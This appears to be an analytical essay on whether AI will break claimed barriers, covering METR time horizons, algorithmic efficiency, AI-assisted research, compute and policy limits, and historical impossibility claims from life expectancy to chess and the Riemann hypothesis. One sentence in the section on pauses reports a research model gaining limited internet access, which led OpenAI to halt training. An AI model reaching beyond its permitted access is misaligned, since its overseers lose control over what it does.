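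Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring a task's length. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Naam mentions this explanation, but it would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Messier work could account for some of the rest.

A constant gap would only delay the trend. Closing a gap of a factor of 33 takes about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

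OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

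METR-style curves drawn through these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges, give the following rough estimates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's original trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because the success curve became flatter. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Naam and his opponents can therefore both find support in the same data by choosing different success rates.

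These estimates are crude because each curve uses only two success rates and the 80% points lie well below the range of the data. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But if the pattern is real, METR's expectation that high reliability will follow the same trend is wrong for this kind of work. On METR's tasks, by contrast, Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, about nine times METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 a few months earlier.

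### Which barriers lie on this scale

The trend is most directly relevant to claims about well-specified software tasks of a given length. The claim that no AI will complete half of the month-long tasks in a fixed set puts the barrier at a time horizon of one month, so a forecaster can estimate its probability. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A forecaster assessing a claim about law or medicine therefore needs a trend from that field.

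Claims about judgment need a different measure, and METR's November update is an early attempt at one. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics partly by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is harder where success is vague or takes years to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the weak results. The results show a present limitation, but METR will need to repeat the tests on later models before anyone can say how fast that limitation is shrinking.

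A barrier may also concern cost. In July 2026 METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. The AI is cheaper than the person only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% gain in speed took very roughly $2,500 of human labour. The six AI models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. A model can therefore have a long time horizon and still cost more than people would for a large research project.

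If a model had at least an even chance of completing every task that people can do, however long, its success curve would never fall below 50% and its time horizon on METR's scale would be infinite. An exponential trend passes every finite length but never becomes infinite, so it cannot give a date for full equality with people in this sense. To get one, a forecaster would have to choose a long but finite task, such as a year's work, and argue that a model able to do it could do the rest.

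The scale also excludes feats that nobody has managed, because METR needs to know the time a human takes on each task, or at least have a credible estimate. For example, nobody could have used METR's chart to predict when AI would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because nobody knew how long that would take a person, or whether a person could do it.

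## What AI progress depends on and what could stop it

METR's chart shows how fast AI has improved at certain tasks, but not why. Step 2 of the argument, that the level will keep rising, depends on the causes of that improvement. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) lists three: better algorithms, more data, and more computing power for training. All three require money, and better algorithms also require researchers to find them.

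### How much comes from better algorithms

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Hernandez and Brown studied AlexNet, a 2012 breakthrough in recognising photographs. By 2019, training a network to match AlexNet took only a 44th of the computation. Chips improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become only 11 times as efficient over those seven years.

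Language models soon outgrow each test, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale by fitting the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Many models took several of the tests, so the fit can compare two models that never took the same one. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

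To separate algorithms from computing power, Ho and colleagues used a second formula,

C = k × ln F + b

where F is the number of operations in training and b is the quality of the training recipe. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each built in several sizes with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. On these figures, better recipes supplied about 0.30 of the yearly 0.55 units. The other 0.25 is what the formula gives if training runs grow about 4.4-fold a year.

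The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Two of the Llama families imply a factor of four or five and the third a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. The "recipe" also includes the training data, so gains from better data count as algorithmic progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time.

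Kaplan also compared models' pretraining loss, which measures how well they predict text after the first stage of training, with their scores on Anthropic's version of Ho's scale. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise on problems, can raise the score without changing the loss. But it also uses computing power, so these figures do not show that better algorithms alone raised the scores. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

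If training runs stopped growing but recipes kept improving at the same rate, reaching a level 1.65 units above today's would take about five and a half years, instead of three on the present trend. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers need computing power to test new recipes.

### Diminishing returns to research

Research tends to get harder as a field matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares progress in several fields with research effort, measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for more than four decades, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Research effort in the US economy as a whole had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster.

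The philosopher David Thorstad used this finding in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to argue against the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate and soon far surpass human intelligence. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a somewhat better AI may take as long as its predecessor, or longer, to find the next one. Thorstad added that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance.

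Ho's formula has that shape, since every tenfold increase in computation adds the same 0.39 units. Whether this is a poor return depends on the scale used. Ho and colleagues found that each unit corresponds to a roughly 40-fold increase in METR's time horizon, so ten times the computation makes the horizon about four times as long.

The main reply to Thorstad is that AI can do research itself. The supply of human researchers grows slowly, but an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and that research effort doubles with each doubling of efficiency. The doublings then come faster and faster if each needs less than twice the effort of the one before, and slow down if each needs more than twice.

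Bloom and colleagues' estimates include examples of both. Each doubling of chip density took about 14% more effort than the previous one. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 3.1% for each 1% rise in output per unit of input, which implies that each doubling takes 8.6 times the effort of the last. The table applies these figures to AI, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

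| Effort compared with the previous doubling | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 times (as for chip density) | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 8.6 times (as for the whole economy) | 4.3 years | 18 years | 80 years |

So diminishing returns alone do not rule out acceleration, and the dispute is about how steep they are for AI algorithms. Nobody outside the AI companies has good data on this. The acceleration in the top row cannot continue for long, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into 28 months. Some other limit would have to stop it.

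The need for experiments could limit AI progress. Research takes both thinking and computing power for experiments, and adding AI researchers increases only the thinking. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays fixed, twice as many researchers produce about 1.4 times the research effort. Progress would then accelerate only if the effort needed for each doubling grew by less than 1.4 times.

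Some algorithms help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Part of the measured progress in algorithms would then come from growth in computing power, and would stop if that growth stopped. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for self-accelerating progress. He thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and computing power does not grow much in that time.

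Thorstad's argument is much weaker against a claim that some barrier will fall someday. Even in the bottom row of the table, the doublings never stop, although the fourth takes a long time.

### Does AI speed up its own development?

In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) later judged that AI was probably speeding developers up by the start of 2026, but could not say by how much, because it had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

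METR's expenditure-horizon test of July 2026 was closer to AI research. The best agent was better value than people only on budgets up to $3,300, which is enough to make a small language model train little more than 1% faster. The agents would therefore add little to a serious research effort. But this was a single public contest, in which people had presumably already found many of the easy improvements.

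*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different skill, choosing experiments. On eight open-ended AI research problems, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, then drew conclusions from the results. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If experiments are the main limit on research, this skill matters most. The test does not show whether models can choose which problems to work on, or plan experiments that take months and a large part of a company's chips.

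Judging by Anthropic's own figures, AI seems mostly to assist with research. Since August 2026 Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and taken part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If the work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from Claude helping people with the rest of the work.

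METR then looked for such a speed-up inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

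The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which since October 2025 has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed very roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. On that estimate, Anthropic's progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

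The 80% is the weakest of these numbers because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. METR's comparison period already includes the first year of those models, but METR thinks causes other than AI assistance still played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's growth before then may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

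Employees' own estimates are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up their work. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but the figure came from informal polls and METR treated it as very weak evidence. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had actually made them slower. And a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

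Readers also cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

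Zvi Mowshowitz went well beyond the evidence when he took the study as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, AI may be less than a year from improving itself without people. A good assistant can double the pace of research once without making it double again, and METR was told that fully autonomous work still contributed little, though it saw signs that this would soon change. METR had expected diminishing returns to prevent a large acceleration, but it found one. This is evidence against the view that AI cannot offset the rising difficulty of research, at least so far and on tasks that a computer can check.

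### Chips, data and money

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress within 12 months. It was not confident of this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Claims about barriers usually concern much longer periods.

Spending is the input whose growth most obviously has to slow. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year and the cost about 2.4-fold. At that rate, the cost of training a leading model would rise from $1 billion to $1.1 trillion in eight years. Investors have already become more nervous. The PHLX index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Yet Anthropic raised $81.3 billion that November in the largest stock market flotation in history,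 according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Chips are also scarce. Android Authority reported in December that the market researcher IDC estimates AI orders and other supply agreements take about half of the available memory capacity.

By Ho's formula, a company that lost half its training compute in a one-off shortage would fall back by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. If computing power stopped growing, the setback would be much larger, because it would increase every year.

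Training data could also run short, but reinforcement learning reduces the need for human text wherever a computer can check a model's attempts at a problem. A shortage of good data is therefore more likely to preserve barriers that involve taste or judgment.

### Pauses, withheld models and legal limits

AI companies have also stopped work by choice. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

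Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no incident had caused the delay. He will extend it if he is not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continues, and he expects it to make up some of the lost time.

Other models stay inside the companies. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be safely released. Withholding a model limits public use without reducing what the technology can do. A barrier may therefore fall in private, and a sceptic who watches only public products will not find out until later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that limits on computing power or automated research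 slow the growth of capabilities, but release delays do not.

In the US, Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Neither is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold over those 18 months.

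A limit on the pace of AI development also needs a measure, and developers can get around one that covers only a single input. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned against relying on loss, which would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Laws that apply only to training runs above 10^26 operations have the same weakness, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold. McCandlish said in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that the company now recommends a threshold of 10^25.

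Competition limits how long any one country will hold back. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models, so an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat.

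### Delay and permanent halt

Nearly all of these obstacles affect when a barrier falls, not whether it can. On the present trend, for example, AI reaches the level 1.65 units above today's in late 2029. If a law froze capabilities for a year, the date would move to late 2030. If training runs stopped growing instead, it would move to mid-2032. A prediction that AI will eventually reach this level would be right in all three cases, but adding a deadline of the end of 2029 would make it wrong in two of them.

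Bostrom's completion conjecture applies only if development does not "effectively cease". An 11-day pause at one company is far from such a halt, and an American law that left other countries free to continue would be too. To count as a halt, a ban would have to be global and permanent and cover every route to the capability, including the cheaper ones that better algorithms keep making possible.

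AI development could also fade without a ban, as Moon landings did when funding moved to other things. If investors lost interest and budgets shrank every year, the total chance of any further breakthrough could be small even if some laboratory always kept trying. This isn't happening in 2026, when demand for AI is strong enough to make phones more expensive, but the conjecture doesn't guarantee that the demand will last.

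## What past claims of impossibility show

Many people who expect a barrier to fall argue from the critics' record rather than from trends in chips, money or algorithms. They reason that experts have often called something impossible shortly before somebody did it, so the next such claim will probably fail too. The strength of this argument depends on how people compiled the list of past claims.

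The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's first law, published in 1962, holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong. One of Clarke's examples was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that flying machines were impractical shortly before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Clarke picked cases in which the experts had been wrong, so they show that such mistakes happen, but not how often.

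### Limits to life expectancy

The best-documented case outside computing is human life expectancy, the average age at which people would die if a given year's death rates applied throughout their lives. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) plotted women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest each year. It rose from a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan, at a nearly constant rate of 0.243 years, or about three months, per year.

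"Broken Limits to Life Expectancy" (2002) charts the limits that experts had announced. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach without "radical innovations", and calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. He had no figures for New Zealand, where the life expectancy of non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 in 1921. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues wrote that people aged 50 should not expect to live more than another 35 years unless researchers learned to slow ageing itself. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996 without such a breakthrough. The limits on the chart, published from 1928 to 1990, were exceeded on average five years after publication.

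*The rise of maximum life expectancy* (Roser, 2020) presents an updated chart as a history of limits that fell "again and again". Oeppen and Vaupel themselves did not claim that life expectancy has no limit. Oeppen told the Los Angeles Times that there must be one somewhere, "but we're nowhere near it" (*We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*). He and Vaupel thought it reasonable to expect record life expectancy to reach 100 in about six decades.

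Progress has since slowed. In 2024 Olshansky and his colleagues compared life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains shrank almost everywhere except in South Korea and Hong Kong. According to Japan's health ministry, life expectancy for Japanese women rose from 84.9 years in 2001 to 87.1 in 2024, a gain of 2.2 years. The old trend would have added 5.6.

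Oeppen and Vaupel (2019) wrote in *The linear rise in the number of our days* that if life expectancy were close to a limit, gains in the record should slow. Those gains have since slowed, which removes their best argument that no limit is near. The slowdown does not prove that a limit is near, because it could have other causes, such as a pandemic.

Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, which covers 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Women's average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from about 72 days in the 1990s to 35 at the end of the period, but the region with the longest-lived women still gained 48 days a year in the 2010s, compared with 56 in the 1990s. They rightly conclude that further progress is possible, though 48 days is little more than half of the 89 days a year in Oeppen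 and Vaupel's trend.

In the leading countries, people born in each year from 1900 to 1938 lived about 0.46 years longer on average than those born a year earlier. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) applied six forecasting methods to people born from 1939 to 2000. The methods forecast gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and an average lifespan below 100 for everyone born in that period.

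More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller gains in the survival of children under five. In Switzerland, these gains added 0.24 years per cohort before 1939 and only 0.07 afterwards, because so few children were still dying. These deaths are already on record, so only the rest of the slowdown is a forecast. When Andrade and colleagues tested their methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, some of the forecasts were too low, but the errors were smaller than the slowdown. Even if death rates fall twice as fast as forecast, the Swiss gain will be 0.32 years per cohort, well below the earlier 0.52.

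The experts who announced limits to life expectancy were wrong, but the trend that proved them wrong has since slowed. Both can be true because those limits were close to the record. The record rose by 0.243 years per year, so a limit that fell after five years was only about 1.2 years above it when announced. In 2002 a life expectancy of 100 was 15 years above the record, and the fall of a dozen nearby limits is weak evidence about one so much further away.

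### Chess

Both enthusiasts and critics of AI made bad predictions about chess. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. He also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem by then.

Hubert Dreyfus attacked these forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and that the program Simon had worked on had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. He also claimed that digital computers could handle problems too complex to calculate completely, such as chess and go, only to a small extent. He thought understanding language in context and recognising distorted patterns were beyond digital computers altogether, and concluded that "the boundary is near".

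Two years later Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, arranged a game between Dreyfus and a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, also of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. According to Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a newsletter printed the game next to the sentence about amateur chess, and Dreyfus objected that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but it is no defense of the general claim. Papert pointed out that if good tournament chess did not count as significant progress, the boundary might lie beyond what most people can do, in which case it was not near, and that if such chess did count, Dreyfus had a poor method of locating boundaries.

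Dreyfus was right that Simon's ten-year forecast was far too short, but wrong about what digital computers could do. They now translate, recognise faces and beat everyone at chess. He was partly right about methods. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suggested that such tasks might need a machine whose individual components do not perform simple, easily described functions. This describes neural networks fairly well, and they have replaced hand-written rules in translation and face recognition. But they run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had explicitly ruled out.

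The world chess champion Garry Kasparov made claims that were easier to check. At a press conference in January 1988, a journalist asked him whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, according to Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*. Their machine, Deep Thought, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. Winter, in *Chess and Computers*, translates a 1989 French interview in which Kasparov said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" IBM's Deep Blue beat him 3½ to 2½ in 1997 (Friedel, 2026, *Kasparov on machine intelligence*).

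In the 1989 interview Kasparov also said that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, including intuition and imagination. He asked whether the journalist could picture a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview. Language models now do all three, but whether they surpass human imagination is still a matter of opinion because there is no agreed test.

### Language models and ARC-AGI

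Carlini once claimed that language models would never write more than a few coherent paragraphs. This was also easy to check, and models were soon writing more. He had been fairly sure, too, that a system trained to predict the next word would not form an internal model of the world. That claim is harder to judge because researchers disagree about what would count as such a model. In 2025 he pointed to a language model that was trained only on the games of weaker chess players but had learned to play better than the players in any game it had seen.

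In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Chollet thought that simply making language models bigger would not be enough to solve them. OpenAI's o3 did well on these puzzles in December 2024, but he could reasonably say that his claim had survived, because o3 reasons at length before it answers and is not simply a bigger model.

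ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, has since published two harder versions. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. ARC-AGI-3 uses small game-like environments that the player must explore. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

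Within eight months, the score went from seemingly hopeless to very good. Whether the barrier has fallen completely depends on whether the adapted setup counts. A bet made in March that no model would reach 100% in 2026 would now depend on the same thing.

None of these tests is a claim of impossibility. ARC Prize looks for puzzles that people can solve and current models cannot, so first scores are low partly because of how it chooses the puzzles. The rapid rise afterwards is evidence of progress, but we can infer little from the low first scores about how far away the barrier was.

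### The Riemann hypothesis and what remains open

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was a much harder problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The Lean community certified it the next day.

No well-known sceptic seems to have said that AI would never prove this conjecture, though mathematicians called it extremely hard. Dreyfus came closest in 1965, when he classified chess together with proofs in areas of mathematics where no mechanical procedure can settle every question. He thought such proofs required human intuition. Number theory is one of those areas. But he expected people and computers to work well together, with people planning and computers filling in details. Alpöge guided the approach to this conjecture at first, but by his own account Claude was far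 ahead of him by the end.

Experts have also misjudged which problems are hardest. According to the mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel, David Hilbert said in a lecture around 1920 that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hilbert thought the youngest people in the audience might live to see Fermat's Last Theorem proved, but that nobody in the room would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no nonzero polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The proof about 2^√2 came in 1930, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, the reverse of the order Hilbert expected.

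Other famous problems are still open, including P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture, which concerns the geometry of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Outside mathematics, no company has publicly solved continual learning.

Calling something impossible, rather than not yet done, requires a reason why every future attempt must fail. The fact that a problem has long gone unsolved is a poor substitute for such a reason. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when it was resolved, longer than P versus NP (55 years) or the Hodge conjecture (76 years) has been open so far.

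The wording of a prediction also matters. AI can prove the Hodge conjecture only if it is true, and can at most refute it if it is false. Anyone who said in 2025 that AI would never prove the Exponential Time Hypothesis was right, because the hypothesis is false. "AI will never settle this question" is therefore a better test of ability than "AI will never prove this statement", although some mathematical questions may be impossible to settle from the usual axioms.

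### Why the remembered cases mislead

Events can refute a claim that something will never happen, but only a proof can confirm it. The "never" claims that events have settled were therefore all wrong, and would be even if 99% of such claims were correct. Optimists who say that something will happen someday have the opposite advantage, because events can confirm their predictions but not refute them.

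Claims of impossibility that turned out wrong also make better stories than those that turned out right. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining perpetual motion machines and solutions to three ancient ruler-and-compass problems: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting the angle. Nobody had yet proved any of these impossible. The Academy was right about all four, contrary to Clarke's law, but few people collect examples like that.

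Suppose experts make 100 claims of impossibility, and 30 turn out to be wrong. If writers retell 90% of the wrong claims and 10% of the rest, readers will hear about 27 claims that were wrong and 7 that held. They will conclude that such claims are wrong 79% of the time, when the true rate is 30%.

Kasparov's "never" is famous for this reason, but chess players disagreed about computers long before he said it. Winter describes a 1963 discussion on Moscow television in which the grandmaster Yuri Averbakh expected machines to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years, while the former world champion Vasily Smyslov thought a machine could not play better than a person. Bobby Fischer wrote in 1968 that a computer could eventually become champion. At a computer chess tournament in 1982, participants' guesses ranged from five years to never, and the most common was around 2000.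 Across all these forecasts, informed opinion was fairly good.

People also tend to name barriers just beyond what is possible at the time, because those are the ones they can picture. This is how Louis Dublin came to propose a limit on life expectancy that women in New Zealand had already passed. Such claims often fail quickly, and their failures make distant barriers look weaker than they are.

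When a claim is vague, its author can change what it means. Kasparov said that he had expected a machine's victory over the best human player to be "the dawn of artificial intelligence", but after losing he called Deep Blue only as intelligent as an alarm clock, according to Fortune (2018). Hsu and colleagues had noted in 1990 that people could interpret such a victory as proof either that machines can model thinking or that chess does not require it. Kasparov may well be right about Deep Blue. But if people stop counting a task as requiring intelligence once a machine can do it, no result can count against the claim that machines lack intelligence.

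Enthusiasts, in turn, stretch words to overstate what machines can do. Dreyfus found that a reviewer had praised a geometry program for discovering a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was one of the simplest in Euclid, and the Greek mathematician Pappus had published the same proof around the year 300. In 1959, a year before a chess program lost to a ten-year-old, a philosopher announced that machines could already play a good game of chess.

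Olshansky's 1990 forecast of life expectancy has been judged both wrong and right, depending on which part is tested. Oeppen and Vaupel counted its limit as broken, because Japanese women aged 50 could expect to live more than 35 further years. Olshansky tested the forecast himself in 2024 and announced "a definitive yes", because gains had slowed as he predicted and he had called an average life expectancy above 85 highly unlikely. Japanese women have passed 85, but the average for the country's men and women together is about 84.

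### Laplace's rule

Someone who trusts the record might put a number on it with the rule that Laplace derived for drawing balls from an urn. After n successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten barriers out of ten have fallen, the eleventh has a chance of 11/12, or 92%.

The rule assumes the trials are interchangeable, like draws from one urn, but barriers are not interchangeable because the easy ones usually fall first. Suppose the odds are 512 to 1 in favor of the first barrier falling, and the odds halve with each later barrier.

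| Barriers fallen so far | Chance for the next by Laplace's rule | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 99% |
| 5 | 86% | 94% |
| 8 | 90% | 67% |
| 10 | 92% | 33% |
| 12 | 93% | 11% |

The rule is too cautious at first and far too confident later, because each success raises its estimate while the remaining barriers get harder. In this example, the first eight barriers all fall 63% of the time, so an unbroken run is not unusual.

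The answer also depends on what people count. If ten barriers have fallen and five of the same age and kind still stand, the rule gives (10 + 1)/(15 + 2), or 65%. Beating a master, a grandmaster and the world champion at chess could count as three barriers or one. The barriers also aren't independent. The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis fell within five weeks of each other because the same generation of AI models had become much better at mathematics, so counting them as two separate successes exaggerates the evidence.

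Even where the rule applies, it does not support the claim that every barrier will fall. After n successes, the chance that the next m trials all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If ten barriers have fallen, the chance that the next 11 will all fall is 50%, and the chance that the next 99 will all fall is 10%. As the list of future barriers grows, the chance that they all fall approaches zero.

### A fair test

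A fair test would start with claims that people record in advance. Each claim would need a task, a measure, a deadline, someone to judge the result, and a limit on how much help and money the AI may have. Without that limit, the judges will face the kind of dispute that arose over the two ARC-AGI-3 setups. Organisers should collect the claims by a fixed rule, such as taking every statement in certain journals during one year that AI will or will not do something, so that forecasts like Simon's count along with those like Kasparov's.

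Forecasters should give probabilities, so that the organisers can score them. A common method is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If Kasparov's "no way" meant a 1% chance that a grandmaster would lose to a computer before 2000, his score was 0.99², or about 0.98. Somebody who said 60% would have scored 0.16. A forecaster who averages above 0.25 over many claims would have done better to say 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.

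The organisers would also have to count the barriers that still stand. Suppose ten limits are published in the same year, and five fall after five years while the other five still stand after 20. The average life of the fallen limits is five years, even though half of the ten have lasted at least 20. Oeppen and Vaupel's average has this weakness because it covers only the limits published up to 1990, all of which had fallen, and leaves out more recent ones that had not.

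Sorting claims by how far the barrier is from the present level would also help. A record of success with barriers one year ahead of the trend could then support a forecast about another barrier at that distance, but not about one 15 years ahead.

A few people have already made claims of roughly this kind. Carlini wrote in March 2025 that he would become much more sceptical of rapid progress if nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one. In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and a panel of judges will decide the result. Because the bet has a deadline, Marcus, the sceptic, can win it, which Kasparov could not do with his open-ended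 claim in 1989.
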